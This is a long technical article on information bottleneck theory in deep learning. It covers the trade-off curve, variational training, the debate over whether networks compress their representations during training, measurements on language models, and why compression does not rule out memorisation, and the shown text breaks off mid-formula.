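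$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{1}{p(z)} \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Here $N(x,\beta)$ makes the probabilities for each x sum to 1. Each input goes mostly to values of z whose label predictions resemble its own, and small differences matter more when β is large. The equations are called self-consistent because each uses the results of the others. To solve them, one starts with a guess and recalculates each in turn. Tishby and colleagues argue that this procedure converges, though not always to the best solution.

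In the four-input example, suppose β is 5 and the current guess has two equally common values of z, which predict label 1 with probability 0.85 and 0.15. The input whose label is 1 with probability 0.8 has a divergence of 0.013 bits from the 0.85 prediction and 1.515 bits from the 0.15 prediction. The update therefore assigns it to the 0.85 value with odds of about 180 to 1. The divergence averaged over all inputs equals the information about the label that Z has lost, which is 0.014 bits here.

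### The trade-off curve and the role of β

The best trade-offs form a curve, with $I(X;Z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(Z;Y)$ on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the origin, where Z is a constant, rises ever more slowly and levels off at $I(X;Y)$. No representation lies above it. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is $1/\beta$. The slope cannot exceed 1, because Z is calculated from X and so cannot hold more information about the label than about the input. In the 1999 paper, the curve leaves the origin with infinite slope, which this inequality rules out. In the four-input example, the curve leaves the origin with a slope of 1/2, passes just above the point for merging in pairs, and reaches 0.405 bits about the label at 2 bits about the input.

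Because the slope at the origin is 1/2, when β is below 2 the gain from predicting the label is always smaller than the penalty for keeping information about the input, so the best representation is a constant. Wu and Fischer (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, show that the objective generally has such a threshold, and that its value depends on the dataset. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) gives an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks trained on a version of the objective to tell 0 from 1, with 20 percent label noise, began to learn only when β rose above about 3.25.

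More thresholds follow as β increases. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) shows that at each one, the representation gains a new component of the correlation between X and Y, in order of decreasing strength. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, each relevant direction of X enters the representation at $\beta = 1/(1-\lambda)$, where λ is the fraction of X's variance along that direction that remains once Y is known. Directions with λ of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would enter at β of about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10.

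### Superfluous information

Since Z depends on the label only through the input, the information it holds about the input splits into two parts:

$$I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call the last term *superfluous information*, meaning what Z keeps about the input beyond the label. In the four-input example, superfluous information is 1.595 bits when every input is kept apart, 0.610 bits when similar inputs are merged in pairs, and 1 bit with the useless pairing. Both pairings have an $I(X;Z)$ of 1 bit, so the total $I(X;Z)$ cannot show whether a representation has kept the right information.

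Substituting this identity into the objective turns it into

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) - (\beta - 1)\, I(Z;Y)$$

The bottleneck objective therefore penalises superfluous information and rewards predictive information. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) starts from this form, replacing β − 1 with a single coefficient γ.

A representation with less superfluous information is also less sensitive to irrelevant variation. Achille and Soatto showed that if the lighting of a photograph has nothing to do with its label, a sufficient representation can hold at most as much information about the lighting as it holds superfluous information in total. However, superfluous information is different from memorised data, because a network can keep the exact lighting of a photograph that was not in its training data.

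### Training a network with a bottleneck

The self-consistent equations require the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody knows for real images. Even with that distribution, calculating the information in a large network would usually be infeasible. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both terms of the objective with bounds that a network can optimise on training examples.

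The bound on predictive information uses a decoder $q(y \mid z)$, a network that predicts the label from Z. The average code length of the labels under the decoder's predictions is at least $H(Y \mid Z)$, so

$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y \mid z)}\right]$$

The bound on compression uses a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian:

$$I(X;Z) \le \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big[p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

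The right-hand side exceeds the true information by the divergence between the actual overall distribution of Z and the reference. Combining the bounds gives the training loss, averaged over the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_i)}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y_i \mid z)}\right] + \beta'\, D\big[p(z \mid x_i)\,\|\,r(z)\big] \right)$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The coefficient β′ multiplies the compression term, so it corresponds to $1/\beta$, and larger values mean more compression. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and Z is the mean plus random noise scaled by the spread. The network can discard information by increasing the noise or by moving the means of different inputs closer together. Standard training has no compression term, and whether a network trained that way still compresses its representations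 is a separate question.

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues measured a test error of 1.13 percent with the bottleneck, compared with 1.38 percent for a plain network and 1.34 percent with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The bottleneck network misclassified about 25 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the plain network. Test error was lowest when the compression term was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, well above the 3.32 bits needed to name a digit. That term is an upper bound, so the true information may have been lower, but the experiment is no evidence that accuracy is highest when the network keeps only enough information to name the digit. With a very small β′, the encoder's noise almost vanished and the network overfitted.

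In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) apply the information bottleneck penalty to networks that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts. On a bird dataset, the penalty raised class accuracy for every type of model they tested, in one case from 70.8 to 72.7 percent. Results on an animal dataset were mixed, and some models lost up to 1.3 percentage points.

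Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, object that a single β ties the penalty on superfluous information to the reward for predictive information. They add a second penalty, which compares each representation with a reference for its own class, and report the clearest gains when training data are scarce. With exact values for every information term, this extra penalty would only change the effective value of β, so any benefit from the class references must come from how the bounds used to estimate those terms behave in practice.

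### What is irrelevant depends on the label

The theory defines relevance only in terms of Y. In Tishby and colleagues' example of recorded speech, the speaker's voice is irrelevant if Y is the transcript, but most of the words are irrelevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

A representation that is ideal for one task can be nearly useless for another. For example, the parity of a die roll is the minimal sufficient statistic for whether the roll is odd or even. But it gives only 0.08 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether the roll is above 3, because two of the three even numbers are above 3 and so is one of the three odd numbers.

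The bottleneck is a limited test of learned structure because it counts real regularities as superfluous when the label doesn't require them. If the label is "dog", the breed is superfluous, although breeds recur in new photographs. A network with a lot of superfluous information may therefore have learned much about the source of its data that the label doesn't require. Low superfluous information is evidence of a narrow representation, which is desirable only if the representation won't be needed for other tasks.

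### A second view in place of the label

Much of modern training uses no labels at all, and then it is unclear what to discard. Federici and colleagues show that with a single unlabelled input, no method can safely reduce $I(X;Z)$ without some assumption about the future task. Their solution is to use two views of the same thing, such as photographs of an object from different angles. They assume that the views are *mutually redundant*, meaning that once either view is known, the other adds nothing about the label:

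$$I(Y;V_1 \mid V_2) = I(Y;V_2 \mid V_1) = 0$$

The second view $V_2$ can then take the place of the label in the chain rule:

$$I(V_1;Z_1) = I(V_2;Z_1) + I(V_1;Z_1 \mid V_2)$$

A representation $Z_1$ of the first view that keeps everything the views share is sufficient for the label, even though training never uses the label. Any other information in $Z_1$ is specific to that view and can be discarded. In practice, the training loss rewards shared information between the two views' representations and penalises differences between the distributions that the encoders produce.

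Suppose two observers see the same die roll, and each records it along with the result of a private coin flip. Each record has 3.58 bits, of which the observers share 2.58. The method keeps the roll and discards the coin flip. Someone who only wants the roll's parity needs 1 bit, so the other 1.58 are superfluous for them, but the representation can also be used to answer any other question about the roll.

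How much the method can discard depends on the views. It can discard nothing if they are identical, and it gives the same result as the bottleneck with labels if they share only the label. When there is only one photograph, researchers create the views by altering it at random. If they shift it slightly, for example, the representation loses the object's exact position, which isn't needed to name the object but is needed by a robot that has to pick it up. The choice of alterations therefore largely determines what the representation keeps, as the label did before, and a bad choice breaks the assumption of redundancy. This kind of training is called self-supervised learning, and Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun consider the optimal representation for it an open question.

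### When the input determines the label

The most serious technical problem arises when each input has only one possible label, as in most image classification. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the curve of best trade-offs then has a corner:

$$I(Z;Y) = \min\big(I(X;Z),\ H(Y)\big)$$

The curve rises in a straight line with slope 1 until Z holds the entire label, then stays flat. Varying the exchange rate β therefore no longer picks out intermediate points on the curve. For any β below 1, the best representation is a constant, and for any finite β above 1, it is a copy of the label. When β is exactly 1, every point on the rising line is equally good.

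Some representations on the line are not useful summaries. If ten digits are equally common, sorting them into two groups of five keeps 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label, whether or not the digits in each group look alike. A representation that copies the label 30 percent of the time and is otherwise blank keeps about the same amounts. The bottleneck therefore ranks a meaningful grouping no higher than an arbitrary one or random forgetting.

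Replacing $I(X;Z)$ with its square in the objective makes every point on the curve reachable, but doesn't make the solutions more meaningful. When Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard objective gave only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and total collapse. The squared version also gave intermediate numbers of clusters, such as six or three. In one run, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared one, but further runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

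The problem remains when the labels are slightly noisy, because all of these results then hold approximately. It also affects any training set in which every input occurs only once, because each input then has only one label in that set, however noisy the source. This includes the randomly labelled training set in the experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, where the optimal representation for any finite β above 1 is again a copy of the label.

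The corner also constrains how the layers of a network can differ. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its last hidden layer must hold the full $H(Y)$ bits about their labels, and so must every layer before it. Later layers can therefore hold less information about the input than earlier ones only by discarding information that isn't needed to predict the label. This contradicts a proposal that early layers predict the label better and later layers lose some of that predictive information in exchange for compression.

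## Whether networks compress their representations during training

Most networks train without the compression term that Alemi and colleagues added to the loss. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that ordinary training still moves each layer towards keeping only the information that predicts the label. Whether this happens depends heavily on how one measures information inside a network.

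### The two-phase claim

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for this compression in small networks. They plotted each layer on the *information plane*, a graph with $I(X;Z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(Z;Y)$ on the vertical axis. These are the axes of the trade-off curve in the previous section. Each layer is one point on the plane, and the point moves as the weights change during training.

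The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, and each pattern had one of two labels. The input therefore had 12 bits of entropy and the label at most 1. The network's layers narrowed from 12 inputs through 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units to 2 outputs. Each hidden unit added up its weighted inputs and applied tanh, an *activation function* that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activity fell into for every pattern. They calculated how much information the list of bins carried about the input and about the label, and averaged the results over 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

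Training seemed to have two phases. In the short first phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label while the training error fell. In the much longer second phase, they kept the information about the label and slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the second phase explains why deep networks generalise so well.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Early in training, different examples push the weights in similar directions, so the weights move steadily towards a lower error. Later, the average push is small compared with the variation between examples, so the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this random movement makes the weights as random as a low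 training error allows, and that such weights maximise $H(X \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the representation is known. Since $H(X)$ is fixed, that would minimise $I(X;Z)$.

One of their own results already complicated the link between compression and generalisation. When they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label. On the usual reading, described in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), the network first overfits the small sample and then loses important information while compressing.

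### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested the claims about the two phases, their cause and their effect on generalisation, and found that none holds in general. They first reproduced the two phases with the original code. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training, yet the network generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with two other ways of estimating information, and in a larger network trained on MNIST, though only from a single training run.

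They explained the contrast with a model small enough to calculate exactly. A single hidden unit receives a Gaussian input X with variance 1, multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh. With 30 bins, the measured information is about 2.6 bits when w is 0.1 and 4.9 bits when w is 1, because larger weights spread the activity over more bins. It then falls to 2.0 bits when w is 10 and 1.15 bits when w is 100. At w = 100, nearly every input gives an output close to −1 or 1, so almost all the activity lands in the two outermost bins and shows little more than the sign of X. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so the measured information in a tanh unit tends to rise and then fall. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so although half of the inputs land in the bin at zero, the rest spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

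The fall in measured information depends on the bins as well as on tanh. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each unit's summed input instead of its output, the compression disappeared in most layers of the original network. They also tried bins as fine as the computer's own number format, which has about four billion values per unit, compared with 30 bins before. With these finer bins, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost any information, and only near the end of training.

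Randomness in the updates, the proposed cause of compression, also failed to explain it. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the full training set, which removes the randomness. The weights' change from steady drift to wandering also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues also point out that wandering describes how much the weights could vary between training runs, whereas $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the input in one trained network. There is no general reason why variation between runs should maximise that uncertainty.

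Compression and generalisation also did not reliably occur together in these experiments. Saxe and colleagues used networks without activation functions, for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a noise level. One such network generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. A tanh network trained on 30 percent of the patterns compressed substantially while overfitting modestly.

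Their last experiment gives the original idea some support. They trained a network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input, $I(X;Z)$, did not fall overall, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still learning to use the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information while $I(X;Z)$ increases, so a rising curve on the information plane is weak evidence that it has discarded nothing.

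### Why the true value is infinite or constant

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains in detail the underlying reason the results depend on the bins. An ordinary trained network adds no randomness, so its representation is an exact function of the input, and the mutual information between the two is either infinite or fixed.

Suppose first that the input is continuous, for example a number X between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and that a unit outputs X/2. Someone who knows this output to one part in a thousand has about 10 bits of information about X. At one part in a million they have about 20 bits. Because the output is exact, there is no limit to this precision, and the information is infinite. In terms of entropy,

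$$I(X;Z) = h(Z) - h(Z \mid X)$$

where h is *differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. Once X is known, Z has a single possible value, which has a differential entropy of minus infinity. Subtracting it gives an infinite result as long as $h(Z)$ is finite. Training changes the weights, but it doesn't change this.

If the input has finitely many possible values, $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $H(X)$, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, two different inputs produce exactly the same representation only for exceptional settings of the weights. For all other settings, Z identifies the input, so $I(X;Z)$ is 12 bits at every layer and every step of training. Even a layer of three units can preserve all 12 bits, because any difference between two representations, however small, is enough to tell the inputs apart.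 ReLU is not strictly increasing, so a ReLU layer can give some different inputs exactly the same representation.

The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted for tanh networks therefore cannot have been a fall in the true $I(X;Z)$. A perfect estimate would have stayed constant throughout training.

### Adding noise

The usual repair is to add random noise to the representation:

$$Z = f(X) + N$$

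Here N is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each unit. Knowing X now leaves the noise unknown, so $h(Z \mid X)$ equals $h(N)$, which is finite, and so is the difference. For a single unit without an activation function, with weight w and a Gaussian input of variance 1, the result is

$$I(X;Z) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Inputs become indistinguishable when their representations are much closer together than the noise level, and the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. Binning has a similar effect because it also discards small differences.

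The measured information depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 1, a weight of 10 gives 3.3 bits and a weight of 1 gives 0.5 bits. But Saxe and colleagues observe that the two networks compute the same function and generalise identically if the next layer multiplies by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. When researchers add noise only for the analysis, a later layer can appear to hold more information than an earlier one, because the noise in one layer isn't passed to the next.

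Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this last problem by making the noise part of the network, both in training and in use. Small amounts of noise did little harm. On MNIST, their network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

They also built an estimator whose error they could bound. To find $h(Z)$, they passed many inputs through the network and recorded the activity of a layer just before the noise. Adding Gaussian noise to each recorded value gives a known mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy can be approximated by random sampling. To find $h(Z \mid X)$, they ran the same input many times with fresh noise in the earlier layers and repeated the calculation. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units. For one set of curves in the 12-digit task, their theorem required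 four billion samples to keep the error below a tenth of the plotted range, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions the same difficulty in a 2020 study of image networks, whose estimator did not scale to the widths of standard architectures such as VGG and ResNet.

### What the falling curves measured

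With a meaningful quantity to track, Goldfeld and colleagues did find compression in some networks, which they traced to clustering. The representations of inputs with the same label move closer together until the noise blurs them into one cluster.

Their simplest example has one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 share a label, and the input 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs are the same. The outputs separate as the weight grows, and if all four were fully distinguishable they would carry 2 bits. The three outputs with the same label then reach the flat end of tanh one after another and merge, and the information dips with each merger. If they merge completely, 0.81 bits remain, which is the entropy of the label. With a higher noise level, the three outputs are indistinguishable from the beginning, and the information only rises. Whether the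 same training run shows compression can therefore depend on the noise level chosen.

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the original 12-digit network with a little noise (standard deviation 0.005). The information rose and fell with the spread of the representations. When they added a constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from reaching the flat ends of tanh, the clusters and the compression almost disappeared. Accuracy on new patterns was 98 percent with the constraint and 97 percent without it. The test loss rose late in training in the unconstrained network, even as two layers continued to compress, but did not rise in the constrained one.

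These experiments also showed that compression does not require activation functions that flatten out at both ends, correcting a claim by Saxe and colleagues. Goldfeld and colleagues built a two-unit example that compresses with leaky ReLU, which never flattens out, and found compression in a version of the 12-digit network with no activation function at all. Flat ends are one of several ways to form clusters, and that network formed them by projecting its inputs onto fewer dimensions.

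The binned information in the early plots was a poor estimate of $I(X;Z)$ but a reasonable measure of clustering, since tightly clustered representations occupy few bins. This measure fails in large layers. In a network trained on MNIST images, Goldfeld and colleagues found that nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own combination of bins, even with only two bins per unit. The binned information therefore stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. Two other measurements revealed clustering in the same network. Most individual units in the third layer lost binned information during training, and in the last two layers images of the same digit ended up closer together than images of different digits.

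### Within-class variance and weight decay

The two-phase account continued in a revised form after these objections. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still presents it as a finding. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) proves theorems that formalise the clustering interpretation and predict when compression occurs.

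They measure clustering by the *within-class variance*, the average squared distance between an input's representation and the mean representation of its class. Let g(X) be the representation before any noise, and $\tilde g(X)$ the same representation divided by the largest length it can have for any input. The within-class variance is then

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde g(X) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde g(X) \mid Y]\big\|^2$$

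With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on this rescaled representation, the superfluous information, which is what Z holds about the input beyond the label, satisfies

$$I(X;Z \mid Y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}\,\log_2 e$$

The factor $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ converts the result to bits. The proof is short. Superfluous information equals $h(Z \mid Y) - h(Z \mid X)$, and the second term is the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so replacing each class with a Gaussian of the same covariance $\Sigma_Y$ can only raise the first term. This gives

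$$I(X;Z \mid Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{\Sigma_Y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. The simpler bound follows because, in natural logarithms, the log-determinant is never larger than the sum of the variances divided by $\sigma^2$.

The simpler bound is useful only when the variance is small compared with the noise. With V equal to 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, it allows at most 0.72 bits of superfluous information. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it allows 72 bits, which is too loose to constrain a collection of 10,000 images, since identifying one image takes only 13.3 bits. With the same noise, the determinant formula gives 3.3 bits if all the variance lies in one direction, so the looseness comes mostly from the last step. A fall in V lowers both bounds, but the information itself could already be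 well below them.

When the noise is scaled to the size of the representation, multiplying every activity by ten no longer adds information, which removes one of the earlier problems. This scaling may also explain part of the disagreement over ReLU. In the ReLU networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, some inputs merged at zero while others spread out without limit, and with a fixed noise level the two effects roughly cancelled.

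The next step is to show that V actually falls. Researchers have observed that late in training, the representations of all the training examples in a class often converge to a single point, and that the class means spread out symmetrically. They call this *neural collapse*. Sakamoto and Sato prove that under certain conditions gradient descent with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, produces the first of these effects. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the training loss falls below $\epsilon_1$ by a time of order

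$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{1}{\epsilon_1}$$

whereas the within-class variance of the training set falls to the order of $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ by a time of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda \eta} \log \frac{1}{\epsilon_2}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small targets. Reducing the weight decay tenfold leaves the fitting time unchanged and makes the contraction time ten times longer. With weak weight decay, the network can therefore fit its training data long before its representations contract, so training would appear to have two phases.

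The delay arises because a network can fit its training data without giving examples of the same class similar representations. Their outputs are nearly the same, but their representations may still differ in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. Weight decay gradually balances the weights of the last two layers, so that the second-to-last layer's output varies only in directions that do affect the last layer's output. The imbalance shrinks at a rate proportional to λη, the weight decay coefficient times the learning rate. Once it is gone, representations that lead to the same output must be nearly the same.

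The theorem needs strong assumptions. The first hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, no later layer can be wider than the one before it, and the activation function must be smooth and always increasing. The starting weights must satisfy a further condition, and the loss must be the squared error. Sakamoto and Sato argue that other known conditions could replace most of these, and that the contraction after fitting does not rely on them. The times in the theorem are upper limits, so the contraction may happen earlier. A separate result for new inputs bounds the difference between the variance on the training set and on the source. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, but it also includes factors that can be large for networks with large weights.

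The experiments agree with the predicted order of events. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST from starting weights eight times the usual size, a setting in which generalisation comes late (known as grokking). Stronger weight decay made both the within-class variance and the estimated superfluous information fall earlier. To estimate the superfluous information, they had to reduce the input and the representation to four dimensions, and some estimates came out negative, although the true quantity cannot be. A second measure of dependence, which avoids estimating entropies, showed the same pattern.

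This is good evidence for a late contraction in networks trained with weight decay, but with a different cause from the one proposed in 2017. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem concerns gradient descent on the full training set, so the random choice of examples plays no part. Adjusting one training setting changes the length of the delay, so that length is not a fixed feature of deep learning.

### Language models

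All these experiments used small networks and classification tasks. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models, mainly the OLMo2 family, whose developers published many checkpoints from training. They used a *soft-entropy* estimator because the older binning method would have needed far too much memory for a model with 64 layers of 5,120 units.

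The estimator first scales the vector that represents each token to length 1, which leaves only its direction. It compares this direction with 100 random directions and turns the 100 similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, with the closest directions getting the highest probabilities. It then averages these probabilities over all tokens, and the entropy of the average measures how widely a layer's representations are spread. Conklin and colleagues repeated the calculation separately for all tokens with the same label, for instance all occurrences of the word "bank". If these point in similar directions while the representations as a whole point in many different directions, Z contains a lot of information about the label. The estimate of $I(X;Z)$ is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within labels. They averaged this estimate over the layers and divided by its largest possible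 value, so the results run from 0 to 1 and are not in bits.

The input X was the current token or the last two, three or four tokens, and Y was the same number of tokens that followed. On 10,000 samples of web text, the representations of OLMo2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, changed in two phases. They first gained information about both X and Y. Then, as the training loss levelled off, information about the current token fell slowly for most of the remaining training, while information about the next token held steady. With three or four tokens of context, both quantities fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that longer stretches of text before and after a token are so similar that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. The two phases also appeared with 50 random directions instead of 100, and on two other collections of text.

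The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the one-billion version did not. After the first phase, its measurements oscillated and moved slowly away from the line that Conklin and colleagues use to mark optimal compression. SmolLM2, a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, also did not approach the line. Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty compressing, perhaps because a given amount of data requires a certain number of parameters.

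A third family of models, Pythia, shows that size alone cannot explain which models compress. Pythia 1.4B went through both phases, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still gaining information late in training. Both had trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion used for the smallest OLMo2 model. The smaller Pythia model may have compressed because it had less data to fit, and the larger one may not have trained for long enough to compress. If so, compression depends on model size, the amount of data and the length of training together.

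Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. These are rank correlations, with information measured at the level of single tokens:

| Measure | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input, $I(X;Z)$ | −0.38 |
| Information about the output, $I(Z;Y)$ | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
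| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

The ratio, which Conklin and colleagues call optimality, had almost no correlation (0.07) with a benchmark for following precise instructions. Models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models are not independent cases, and a better training recipe could raise both the ratio and the scores. The strongest correlation in the table involves a specific kind of information that models keep, not how much they discard.

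The claim that language models approach optimal compression depends on a simplified bound. Calculating the real trade-off curve for natural language is infeasible, so Conklin and colleagues used the line where $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z)$. No representation calculated from X alone can lie above this line, but even the best possible one may lie far below it. In the four-input example from the previous section, merging similar inputs in pairs is almost optimal, yet the ratio of $I(Z;Y)$ to $I(X;Z)$ is only 0.39. A model's distance from the line therefore depends on both how much unnecessary information it keeps and how hard text is to predict.

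Short contexts weaken the bound further. A language model calculates the representation of a token from everything before it, up to 512 tokens in these measurements, but X covers four tokens at most. The representation can therefore hold information about the next word from much earlier in the text, so $I(Z;Y)$ could exceed $I(X;Z)$ even without estimation error. Some of the four-token estimates appear to exceed the bound, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to the small number of samples for each four-token sequence.

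These measurements also do not test for memorisation. The labels are tokens, so $I(X;Z)$ reflects how well a representation distinguishes one word or phrase from another. Detecting memorised data would require labels that identify particular training examples, or a comparison between text the model had trained on and equivalent text it had not. Conklin and colleagues made no such comparison, and their main samples came from C4, a web collection that makes up a substantial part of OLMo2's training data.

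## Why a compressed representation can still contain memorised data

Suppose a network does compress its representations, by whichever measure one prefers. People who take this as a sign of learned structure usually rely on an argument like the following:

1. Learned structure takes few bits, because a rule is shorter than a list of its consequences.
2. This network's representation Z holds few bits about the input.
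3. Therefore Z reflects learned structure and not memorised data.

The conclusion doesn't follow, since memorised data might take few bits too. The premises are also about the bits of different things. Calling a rule short means that the encoder, the map from inputs to representations, takes few bits to describe. Premise 2 is about the number of bits in the encoder's output for a single input, which can be very small even if the encoder is a very long list of memorised inputs and their representations.

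### A lookup table that is more compressed than a rule

Let the inputs be the 256 strings of eight binary digits, all equally likely. A rule network outputs the first digit, so Z is 1 for half of the strings and $I(X;Z)$ is 1 bit. A lookup network has stored 100 strings with random labels, 50 of each kind. It outputs 1 on the 50 strings labelled 1 and 0 on the other 206. Its output depends only on the input, so $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy of Z:

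$$I(X;Z) = \tfrac{50}{256}\log_2\tfrac{256}{50} + \tfrac{206}{256}\log_2\tfrac{256}{206} \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

The lookup table is therefore the more compressed representation. It makes no errors on its training strings, but if half of the other 156 strings have the label 1, it gets 78 of the 256 wrong, a generalisation gap of 30 percentage points. With longer strings, the same table looks even more compressed and generalises worse. For 20-digit strings, of which there are about a million, $I(X;Z)$ falls to 0.00075 bits and the network is wrong on almost half of all inputs.

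What differs is the encoder. Choosing one of eight digits takes 3 bits, while storing 100 random labels takes about 100.

Subtracting the information about the label doesn't solve the problem in practice. On the training strings alone, the lookup network's Z is identical to the label, so it holds no superfluous information (what Z keeps about the input beyond the label). Over all 256 strings, it holds 0.48 bits of superfluous information, whereas a rule network with the correct rule holds none. But calculating this requires labels for the strings outside the training set, and anyone who has those can count the network's errors instead.

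### The conjectured bound and its counterexample

In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured that a compressed representation guarantees a small generalisation gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of size n, the gap would be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The idea comes from counting possible classifiers. A representation $Z$ with $I(X;Z)$ bits has roughly $2^{I(X;Z)}$ distinguishable values. If there are two labels, the rest of the network can only assign one of them to each value, so the number of possible classifiers is limited. When $I(X;Z)$ is large, removing one bit from $Z$ would help as much as doubling the training set.

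With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the lookup network's gap is 16 points, but its actual gap is 30. The bound for the rule network is slightly looser, at 17 points.

The encoder is learned from the training data, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed before training. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives a general counterexample. In any problem with two equally common labels where each input has one correct label, an encoder can map each training input to its label. On the training set, Z then has 1 bit and holds all the information about the label, so it is an ideal solution to the information bottleneck problem. The encoder can still map other inputs arbitrarily, so its predictions for them may be no better than chance.

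A fixed encoder prevents this kind of memorisation. If Z has two values and training cannot change which inputs get which value, the layers after Z can compute only four functions from Z to a binary label. The chance that any of the four fits 100 random labels is at most $2^{-98}$. The same reasoning applies to a network whose early layers were trained on other data and then frozen. A representation with few bits therefore rules out memorisation in the layers after it, but the layers that produce it can still memorise the data.

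Even for fixed encoders, the guarantee is weaker than the conjecture suggests. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that a sample of about

$$\frac{2^{6H/\epsilon}}{\epsilon^2}$$

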